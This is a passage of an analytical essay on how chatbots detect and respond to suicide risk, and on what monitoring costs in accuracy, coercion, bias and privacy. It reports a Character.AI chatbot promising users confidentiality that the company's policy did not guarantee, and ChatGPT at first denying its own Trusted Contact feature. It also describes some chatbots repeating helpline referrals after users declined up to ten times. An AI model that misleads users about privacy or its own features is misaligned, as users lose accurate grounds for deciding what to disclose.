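In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and the participants judged each reply. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14% of its replies. When clients mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, the model was about a sixth as likely to invite them to say more if they mentioned it on the seventh turn as if they mentioned it on the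 first.

Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal and worry it could feel like rejection to someone who had turned to a chatbot to avoid stigma. But every turn both added a disclosure and made the conversation longer, so the study can't show which made the model less inviting. It also covers only one model and didn't measure the effect on real users.

Newer chatbots mostly offer to keep talking. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Fourteen of the chatbots each offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies to these refusals. The other three were the most persistent in recommending outside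 help.

The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, almost always in the first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

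Chatbots that made more referrals didn't always ask about the user's safety more often. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both kept repeating referrals, but after the change of subject, Gemini asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 91% for Luna. However, the chatbots that dropped referrals sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support, which could discourage someone from turning to other people.

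Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it. This is a missed opportunity, because someone who can't afford a therapist needs different help from someone who is afraid of being taken to hospital. Asking also takes little effort, and the answer could show that the flag was a mistake.

Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated user was always at risk, so the study can't measure how much persistence harms people who aren't. A novelist who wanted help with a farewell scene would probably tolerate one helpline number, but she might switch to another product after ten in a row.

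### How accurate a model must be to justify a phone call

More intensive responses to a flag also take up professionals' time. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues calculated how accurate a model must be to justify two kinds of help for US adults who have a primary care doctor. In their simulation, each flagged person first has a short appointment, which costs $76. A safety plan with about four follow-up phone calls costs another $96 per person and is assumed to reduce suicide attempts by 17% for a year. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) costs $1,088 and is assumed to reduce attempts by 53%.

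Ross and colleagues counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health. These are the minimum requirements for a model with a specificity of 95%:

| Response | Sensitivity | PPV for a suicide attempt | PPV for death by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and phone calls | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| CBT | 36% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

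At a PPV of 0.07%, about 1,400 people receive the safety plan and calls for each one who would otherwise die by suicide within a year. If the calls prevent 17% of those deaths, as assumed, the programme would have to reach about 8,400 people to prevent one death. At $172 per person, this comes to about $1.4 million per death prevented, before subtracting any savings on medical care.

Several existing models meet these requirements. The earlier hypothetical model that screened a million chatbot users would too, since its PPV for death within a year was 0.13%. It seemed hard to think of anything a company should do for those flagged users but not for everyone, but phone calls may be an exception. However, if the calls worked only half as well as assumed, the required PPV would double to 0.14%, and the model would narrowly fail.

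These treatments are likely to have a smaller effect among chatbot users, because most of the evidence for them comes from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Someone who has never asked for help may not answer a call arranged by a chatbot company. Ross and colleagues had no data on harms such as stigma, so they counted only the financial cost of a false positive. They recommend pilot studies and consider it too early for any large programme.

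The economic case is stronger for patients at much higher risk. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an English analysis of OxMIS, the model for people with severe mental illness. Giving extra care to patients with an estimated risk of at least 1% saved money and slightly improved health. This analysis was also a simulation, so the result depends on the extra care working as expected.

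### What happened when clinics acted on predictions

The largest programme in use is REACH VET, which the US veterans' health service began nationally in 2017. Each month, a model estimates every patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days and flags the top 0.1% at each facility. That was about 6,800 patients a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. Clinicians then review each flagged patient's treatment, contact the patient and offer more support, such as a safety plan.

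Flagged patients tend to improve whether or not anyone helps them, because a model usually flags people at an unusually bad time. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, found that even before the programme existed, the share of top-risk patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 7 percentage points from the six months before they reached the top 0.1% of predicted risk to the six months after. To separate the programme's effect from this improvement, the researchers compared top-risk patients before and after the programme began, and subtracted the changes among patients just below the cut-off, who were never flagged.

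The programme appeared to reduce the share of patients with a documented attempt by 5 percentage points over six months. Without adjustment for age and sex, the reduction was only 2 points, or one fewer patient with a documented attempt for every 50 flagged. The smaller figure may be more realistic, because the groups differed too little in age and sex for the adjustment to matter this much. Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and more of them received a new safety plan. However, attempts were already trending slightly differently in the groups being compared, which may explain part of the effect.

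REACH VET has not clearly reduced suicide deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and found no significant difference in suicide deaths. The two-year estimate was an 8% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. A study would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. Dent and colleagues also suggest that the programme may help people who attempt suicide more than those who die by suicide, who are more often older, male and physically ill.

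By Ross and colleagues' standard, these flags are easily accurate enough to justify phone calls. About 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide within six months, four times the PPV that the standard requires over a full year. The standard assumes that calls prevent deaths as well as attempts, which hasn't been shown for REACH VET.

Even if flagging patients did prevent suicides, it would have little effect on the total number of deaths. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths, so saving every flagged patient would have prevented fewer than 2% of those deaths. The main reason is that a service that flags one patient in 1,000 can reach only a few of those who will die.

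Clinicians also have to notice a flag before they can act on it. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of showing flags to clinicians in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days and flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, all with an estimated risk of at least 2%. For a random half of the flagged visits, the clinician saw a pop-up alert, and for the rest, a note about elevated risk appeared in a side panel.

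Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of visits with only the note. They documented an assessment in 22% of the pop-up visits and 4% of the note-only visits, compared with 8% among similar patients the year before. The note was therefore of little use, but a hospital can't turn every warning into a pop-up, because clinicians ignore alerts when they see too many.

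The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented attempts. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin, a problem that Walsh and colleagues don't discuss. Its average estimate for the 561 flagged patients was about 3.4%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days. The hospital's records showed no attempts and no suicidal thoughts. Other hospitals may have treated some attempts, but probably not all 19. A patient at the 2% threshold therefore probably had a real risk well below 2%.

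### False alarms in schools

Many US schools use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices. One such product, Gaggle, sent the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, the Associated Press reported in August 2025. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 about homework. The alerts also covered problems other than self-harm, so these figures don't give a PPV for suicide risk.

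If about one alert in three is correct, there are two false alarms for every correct alert. By the threshold rule, a response is worthwhile if its harm to a pupil who is fine is less than half its benefit to a pupil who isn't. A quiet conversation with a school counsellor would very likely pass this test, but a compulsory trip to hospital might not.

The Associated Press also reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, but the figures don't show how many. Software that only sends a message to a school can therefore lead to the most coercive response in the table.

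### Police visits and involuntary admission

A police visit could save someone who has stopped answering messages, but a company that requested one for every flag would send police to many people who didn't need them. By the earlier estimates, at most 2% to 7% of users who express planning attempt suicide in the same week. At a PPV of 16%, that would mean at least 90 visits, and perhaps more than 300, for each person who would have made an attempt. Some of the people visited would have been flagged by mistake, such as crime novelists. Others would be in real distress but no immediate danger, and a police visit could make their distress worse.

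The best evidence on what may follow a flag comes from Emanuel and colleagues. Simply comparing people who were admitted with people who were released would be misleading, because doctors try to admit those at greatest risk. For example, Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026) reports that people whose first treatment was involuntary were functioning less well five years later. The treatment may have harmed them, or they may already have been more ill.

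Emanuel and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using differences in how often doctors admit people. Which emergency doctor evaluates a patient in Allegheny County depends mostly on who is on duty, so it is close to random. Doctors near the lenient end admit about 64% of the people they evaluate, and those near the strict end admit about 93%. If patients who happen to see strict doctors do worse afterwards, the extra admissions are the likely cause.

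The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65. An estimated 43% were judgement calls, in which some doctors would have admitted the patient and others would not. For these patients, admission raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. It also raised the risk of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%.

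The likely explanation is disruption to people's lives. Admission reduced earnings and increased homeless shelter use among people who had not recently used one. It didn't noticeably increase the use of outpatient care or prescribed medication, which might have offset the disruption.

These results don't apply to people whom every doctor would admit, and admission may well save lives in that group. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, Emanuel and colleagues warn against concluding that all involuntary admissions do more harm than good. The study also combines suicides with overdoses, so it can't show how much of the increase was in suicide. It covers only one county, and many of the patients were there because someone considered them a danger to others.

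This comparison mostly leaves out the effect of the police visit itself, because police usually bring people to hospital whether or not the doctor then admits them. Any harm from the visit would affect both groups and cancel out.

Admission appears to do more harm than good, on average, for judgement-call patients, so by the threshold rule a more accurate model wouldn't justify admitting more of them. A better model would help only if it could identify the people who benefit from admission, which is a different task from predicting who is at risk. Most people sent to hospital because of a chatbot flag would probably be judgement-call patients, since the evidence would often be an ambiguous conversation and a person who says they are fine.

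Coercion can also affect people who were never flagged. *Fear, Force, and Inequality* (Sears, 2026) describes research on how the fear of hospitalisation silences veterans. A count of false positives does not include this harm.

### Errors fall unequally

The threshold rule requires a trustworthy estimate of p for each person, and some models are less accurate for some racial groups. Yates Coley and colleagues tested suicide prediction models on the records of people who had visited mental health specialists. Psychiatric News (2021) reported that the models may be less accurate for Black and American Indian or Alaskan Native patients. One likely reason is that the models are trained on health records, which contain less information about people who have had less access to care. Coley told MDedge that nobody can know whether a model will be useful or harmful without evaluating it.

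Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people, of whom 100 are cases. A model has a specificity of 95% in both, but a sensitivity of 45% in the first group and 25% in the second. (These figures are invented.)

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 45 | 25 |
| Cases missed | 55 | 75 |
| Non-cases flagged | 495 | 495 |
| PPV | 8.3% | 4.8% |

The second group has just as many false alarms but gets little more than half the benefit. A response that does slightly more good than harm in the first group could do net harm in the second. If the company reported only the combined sensitivity of 35%, readers would not see this difference.

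Even equally accurate flags could have unequal consequences if the responses to them differ. Black people accounted for 28% of the evaluations that Emanuel and colleagues studied but only 13.5% of the county's population, so they were evaluated at about 2.5 times the rate of other residents. The gap could reflect differences in need or in access to earlier care, so it doesn't prove that doctors or police made more mistakes about Black people. But it does mean that a flag may be more likely to lead to coercion for some people than for others.

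A chatbot detector could make similar errors with dialects, slang or languages that were rare in its training data, even though it doesn't rely on health records. To check, a company would need to compare the detector's errors across groups, but it often doesn't know its users' race. It could ask a sample of volunteers for their race and have clinicians read their conversations, but this would mean collecting more sensitive data.

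## What monitoring costs in privacy and candour

Checking a detector for racial bias would mean collecting more sensitive data, as would most of the other improvements described so far. Longer histories, written notes and human review all give a company more information about its users' mental health. Users can lose privacy when the company infers something new about their health, when it stores that inference, and when it shares it with people they never told.

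The woman who asked about her CV, her dog and a letter to an old teacher wrote nothing about her health. If a system combines her messages and flags her as possibly suicidal, the company holds a claim about her that she never made and may not know about. If she is just moving abroad, the claim is also false. The company does her fairly little harm if it uses the claim for one gentler reply and then discards it. If the company stores the claim, it can affect later conversations, and anyone who gets into the records can read it. If her sister finds out, the company can't undo that by deleting the record.

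A stored risk score can be more dangerous than the messages it was based on, even though it contains much less information. Someone who obtained a million people's chats would have to search them for signs of suicidal thoughts, but with the scores they could immediately pick out the people rated as high risk.

### Who can see a risk record

The chatbot has to process every message to reply, so a classifier that reads the same message doesn't expose it to anyone new. The loss of privacy comes from what the classifier produces and how the company later uses it. OpenAI says it may explore whether methods like its safety summaries could help in areas such as biology or cyber safety. OpenAI also uses earlier chats to protect other people. When someone's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI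 Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

A chatbot that keeps notes on a user's risk of self-harm does so to help that user. Notes about bioweapons are meant to protect other people from the user, and a mistaken one could lead the chatbot to refuse a biology student's coursework questions for weeks. Users who accept monitoring for their own safety haven't agreed to that risk.

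Human reviewers correct some of the software's mistakes, but they have to read private messages to do it. At the earlier detector's PPV of 16%, reviewers would read the chats of about five people who weren't expressing suicidal planning for each one who was. Users may not expect other people to read their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that third-party companies review millions of conversations without consent. The allegation covers review in general, not just for self-harm.

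Courts can demand records too. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations with psychotherapists in 1996, but a chatbot isn't a licensed therapist. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* warns that chats about health and emotional problems may be accessible even though they feel private. A parent's old risk score could plausibly come up in a custody dispute, and the other side would have little reason to mention the detector's false-positive rate.

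Some records reach the police without a court order. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline to compare them with. The announcement was about violence, so the figure isn't evidence that OpenAI now reports people for suicidal thoughts, which it said in 2025 it didn't do.

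Stored chats can be stolen. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, demanded money from the patients and put therapy notes online. A chatbot company holds similar material about far more people. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips compares companion chatbots with the genetic-testing company 23andMe, where a data breach contributed to financial trouble and then bankruptcy, a process in which intimate data can be sold.

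### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing by the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without their permission. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a "therapist" character made a similar promise to consumer groups testing it.

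The written policy, however, told users that the company did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration", but allowed it to transfer the information if the business was sold. The company had updated the policy in July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that Oregon's attorney general later announced that he had secured an independent monitor to review the sale.

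Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine user data conditions for the Character.AI sale, but the draft contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 14 November Character.AI picked an initial bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. In the $10 million contract, Character.AI made promises about user consent and age checks that would expire when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

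Forty-two attorneys general filed an objection to the planned auction of Character.AI users' private chats. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) gives the fullest account. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had talked to "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, along with Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged.

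The announcement doesn't specify what the scores measured, so some may have nothing to do with self-harm. But it shows how a safety record can become something a company can sell. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* notes that earlier in 2026 Character.AI had announced stronger oversight of conversations and better help for users who mentioned self-harm. Critics had asked for these measures, but not for records that could be sold to strangers.

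The attorneys general objected that, under the contract's terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data without telling users. They wanted the court to reject those terms and keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Before the contract existed, Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, had told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old policy unless users agreed to change it. The states' reading is probably more reliable because it was based on the actual terms.

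*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder anyway, after Character.AI disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their chat histories. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

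The company's argument is partly convincing. Many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and the service can't continue unless the data moves. But this doesn't explain why old risk scores should move too, since users can log in without them.

The company also says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer. This is a real concession, but it seems not to cover chats that adult users wrote as minors. Someone who wrote about self-harm at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account, so those chats may still go to the buyer. The chats of children who gave a false age may also be sold. The states' filing, quoted by Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, objects to the sale of any chats that users created while they were minors.

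### How the law treats an inferred condition

In the European Union, a guess about someone's mental health can have the same legal protection as a diagnosis. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about health unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice reads this broadly:

- In 2022 it held that information from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact counts as sensitive itself.
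- In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.
- In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer is the patient.

Together, these rulings very likely make a self-harm flag health data about the person flagged, even when the flag is mistaken, as it was for the crime novelist.

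The company therefore needs an exception. The most obvious is explicit consent, which requires more than accepting general terms of service. Another covers someone's "vital interests", but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a user who is typing messages can usually consent. A third allows processing for a substantial public interest set out in national or EU law. The UK's version includes a condition for protecting individuals at risk, which can apply without consent in some circumstances. It is uncertain how far a chatbot company could rely on that condition to scan every user's messages routinely.

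OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives legitimate interests, and in exceptional cases vital interests, as the legal basis for handling the contact's name and address, which aren't health data. The page doesn't give a legal basis for drawing conclusions about the user's risk of self-harm, which is a harder question.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Showing a user a helpline banner almost certainly doesn't have such an effect, but automatically messaging their mother probably would. The GDPR allows such decisions only in limited cases, and those based on health data need explicit consent or a law in the public interest.

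Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the reviewer really makes the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who spends a few seconds on each flag and approves nearly all of them might not count as making the decision.

The US has no general equivalent. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to a general chatbot. Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, explicitly covers mental-health information that a company infers from non-health data, including with machine learning. A company needs consent to collect this information unless doing so is necessary to provide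 a service the user asked for, and it is debatable whether self-harm monitoring is a necessary part of a chatbot. Nevada has a similar law, and California's privacy law treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information.

Washington also requires a signed authorisation before a company sells health data. But a transfer in a bankruptcy doesn't count as a sale under the law if the buyer takes control of the assets and the transfer meets the law's other requirements. California has a similar exclusion. So the strictest rule about selling health data may not apply in a case like Character.AI's, where users had the least say over the new owner. Under federal law, a company can't share the data of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

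### What each safeguard costs in accuracy

A company can collect and keep less data than the law allows. Each way of limiting data makes detection worse in some respect, though not always by much.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it costs in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The number of people with a record | Old but important facts disappear |
| Minimal note | What a reader can learn | Nobody can recheck the original messages |
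| Processing on the device | The company's access to the result | A smaller model, and errors that are harder to measure |
| Access and correction | How long mistakes last | Some people at risk delete accurate records |

Expiry dates matter most for false positives, which build up for as long as records are kept. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless users each week and its errors are independent. If each flag lasts four weeks, about 3% of those users have a false record at any time. If it lasts a year, about 34% do. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about 38 million people for four-week flags and 410 million for one-year flags. Both figures would be lower if the errors fell repeatedly on the same users.

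Deleting records after a short time probably does little to hinder judging whether someone is in danger tonight, since recent messages matter most. But a past suicide attempt remains a risk factor for years. A company could keep records of attempts longer than records of moods, but then it would be keeping the most sensitive information the longest. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for "a limited time" and didn't specify the number of days when it announced them.

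A court can also override a planned deletion date. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing over copyright wanted them as evidence. The obligation lasted until September. Never creating a record protects users from this better than planning to delete it later.

Minimal notes protect people less than they seem to. "Possible suicide risk, 14 October" is only five words, but it reveals what an employer or an ex-husband would care about and gives the next model very little information. The earlier note explaining the code word "red" reveals slightly more and is far more useful. The best notes for both privacy and accuracy may be those that explain why a flag was a false alarm, such as the one about the crime novel, which would embarrass hardly anyone.

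If the company deletes the original messages and keeps the note, no one can check whether the note was right. The company would have to choose between keeping more data and leaving possible mistakes uncorrected.

**Processing on the device** means running the detector on the user's phone or computer. It suits an app that scans text the company never otherwise receives. It protects privacy less in most chatbots, because the messages still go to the company's servers to get a reply. Only the detector's conclusion stays on the device, so a buyer or a court can't get it from the company. Someone who shares the device might still find it, and for a user with a controlling partner, that could be worse than the company having it.

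A model that fits on a phone is usually less accurate than one in a data centre. The company also can't see its mistakes, but there is a partial solution from survey research, called randomised response. Each phone flips a coin. On heads, it reports truthfully whether it flagged its user that week. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a share p of users are flagged, the share of phones that report "yes" is:

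share reporting "yes" = 0.25 + 0.5 × p

The company can estimate the true share, p, without knowing whether any particular "yes" is real. With 10 million phones and a p of 0.15%, the estimate would usually fall between about 0.10% and 0.20%. That is precise enough to notice if a detector suddenly flags ten times as many people, but it doesn't show how many of the flags are correct. To measure that, the company would need some users to volunteer their conversations.

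**Access and correction** is the one safeguard that could make flags more accurate. The GDPR gives people the right to see their data and have errors corrected. Suppose a company shows users every flag about them and lets them delete it. If, to use invented figures, half of the wrongly flagged users and a tenth of those who really are planning suicide delete their flags, the earlier detector's PPV rises from 16% to 25%, while its sensitivity falls from 100% to 90%. That fall would matter a great deal if the users it then misses were the people in most danger, which is possible, since someone determined to act has a reason to hide it.

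A user can correct a false record of a suicide attempt by showing that she never made one. An estimated self-harm risk of 5% is harder to correct, because most people with an accurate estimate of 5% won't harm themselves, so the fact that she hasn't doesn't show that her estimate was wrong.

### Three systems and whose consent they asked for

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a crisis helpline, launched an app called Samaritans Radar in October 2014 for people who wanted to look out for their friends on Twitter. The app scanned the tweets of every account a subscriber followed, so one subscriber who followed 500 people put all 500 under monitoring. When it found a phrase that suggested distress, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet. It didn't ask the people who had written the tweets for permission or tell them they were being monitored.

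Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were already public. Critics replied that a stalker or bully could sign up and get an email whenever a target was most vulnerable. Some people with mental-health problems said they would stop tweeting about how they felt. The charity suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently in 2015. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, thought the app was unlikely to have complied with the law.

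The app took a remark that followers might have scrolled past, labelled it as a sign of distress and sent it to people its writer hadn't chosen. People who argued over whether tweets are public missed the main problem, which was that this labelling and sharing reduced the writer's privacy even if the original tweet was public.

In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos that suggested suicidal thoughts, partly from friends' comments such as "Are you ok?". It didn't ask anyone for specific consent, and users could opt out only by leaving Facebook. Trained reviewers checked the flagged posts, and the company could contact emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in November 2018 that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide. He didn't say how many of them were in danger, so we can't tell from the total whether the visits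 did more good than harm.

Facebook didn't offer the system in the EU. Its sister service Instagram introduced a version in Europe in 2020 that could make posts less visible but didn't refer them to reviewers who might call for help. Instagram attributed this limit to the GDPR. European users therefore had more privacy but went without whatever benefit those reviewers provided. Nobody can tell from the published figures how large that benefit was.

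ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, asks both the user and the contact for consent. The contact has to accept the role, and ChatGPT warns the user before it sends an alert. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

OpenAI's help page guarantees that a conversation won't go to human review under this feature unless the user has received the warning. Users therefore know that a stranger may be about to read the chat, and can call their contact first. The page also gives the trigger as talk of suicide, which is narrower than the talk of self-harm described in the May announcement, although this may only be a change of wording.

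The notice to the contact gives the user's name and states that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern. It includes no chat text, which keeps details such as what the user wrote about their marriage private, but it still reveals the most sensitive fact. It may also arrive as a text message that someone else can see on a locked screen. The sample notice includes an honest warning that the system may have misread the conversation, but this may not reassure a frightened parent.

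Consent of this kind works only for people who know about the feature. Users have to find it in the settings, and NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. When the reporter's colleague asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot suggested that the colleague might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after being corrected. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers, and said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone typing about suicidal thoughts.

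Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would prefer to invite every user to choose a contact before an emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside also wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Lockman, whom NPR also interviewed, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to sign up.

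If she is right, the feature mostly reaches people who already have someone to talk to. Low enrolment also limits what detection can achieve. If 3% of the users who express suicidal planning have set up a contact, a system that detects 90% of these users can alert a contact for only 2.7% of them. A better detector would barely raise that figure, but prompting users to add a contact during account set-up might raise it a lot, with almost no loss of privacy.

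### Whether people hold back when they are monitored

A detector can only find what people are willing to write. If monitoring makes them write less, the detector becomes less sensitive, and tests on existing chats won't show the loss.

People often hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians because of what might happen next. In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent mentioned fear of being put in hospital against their will. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed 26 patients who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. Some said they had no such thoughts at the time, while others had feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control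 over what happened to them. Both studies selected people who had reported no suicidal thoughts or had hidden them, so the findings help explain concealment but don't show how common it is.

*Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner and colleagues, 2011) compared what soldiers reported under their own names with what they reported anonymously. Soldiers in a US Army brigade completed a routine named health screening after returning from Iraq, and about half also answered the same mental-health questions in an anonymous survey. Reported rates of suicidal thoughts, depression and post-traumatic stress were two to four times as high in the anonymous survey as in the named screening.

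This is strong evidence that people hold back when an answer goes on their record. The effect could easily be smaller for chatbot users, since a soldier's career may depend on the answer. Chatbot users also already have accounts in their own names, so the relevant comparison is between named accounts with and without monitoring.

Candour also depends on whether people think a human is watching. Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had people talk to an on-screen virtual interviewer. Those who believed that software controlled it were less afraid of disclosure, and showed more sadness, than those who believed that a person did. This suggests that automated detection alone may reduce candour less than human review does. However, this was a laboratory study of general interviews, and the participants weren't in a suicidal crisis.

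Evidence from everyday monitoring is weaker. In a 2021 survey of US school pupils by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% agreed that they don't share their true thoughts or ideas because they know their school monitors what they do online. The answers were self-reported, and the survey wasn't about suicide. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, measured behaviour directly and found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by at least a fifth after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. People may react differently to monitoring by a worried relative than to monitoring by the security services.

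Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether telling chatbot users about self-harm monitoring changes what they disclose. So it is still conjecture that monitoring silences users, or that they would move to an unmonitored model running on their own computer. Many people discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT even though OpenAI has publicly described its monitoring, so monitoring doesn't silence everyone, but many of those people may not know about it. Character.AI's users were similarly open with a chatbot that had promised them confidentiality, and they might have written less if they had known that a buyer could get the chats.

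It is possible to work out how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit. Suppose each person who discloses suicidal thoughts gets a benefit r from the chatbot's reply. Monitoring detects a share s of them and gives each an extra benefit a, for example from a call by a friend. It also makes a share c stop disclosing, so they lose both. Monitoring still does more good than harm to this group if:

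(1 − c) × (r + s × a) > r

which is the same as:

c < (s × a) / (r + s × a)

If the system detects 80% of people and the friend's call is worth half as much as the chatbot's reply, monitoring is worthwhile as long as it silences fewer than about 29% of them. If the call is worth a tenth as much, the limit drops to about 7%. The formula leaves out the harm of false alarms. It also treats everyone alike, though the people who go silent may be those with the most to fear from an alert, such as a teenager whose parents are the cause of the distress.

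A company could measure c by showing a clear notice about self-harm monitoring to a random half of new users, showing the other half the usual terms, and comparing how many people in each group mention suicidal thoughts over the next few months. The groups would need to be large because few users mention such thoughts, but a company with a billion users could easily make them large enough. The difference would rightly include people who left the service, since they also no longer tell the chatbot anything.

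## Whether a company that can see risk must act on it

A company could treat monitoring across conversations as an optional feature or as something it owes its users. The argument that it has a duty runs roughly as follows:

1. The company holds information about a user's danger that nobody else has.
2. It can tell from this information who is in danger.
3. Those people would be better off if it acted.
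4. The cost to everyone else is proportionate.
5. The company therefore has a duty to monitor users across conversations and act on what it finds.

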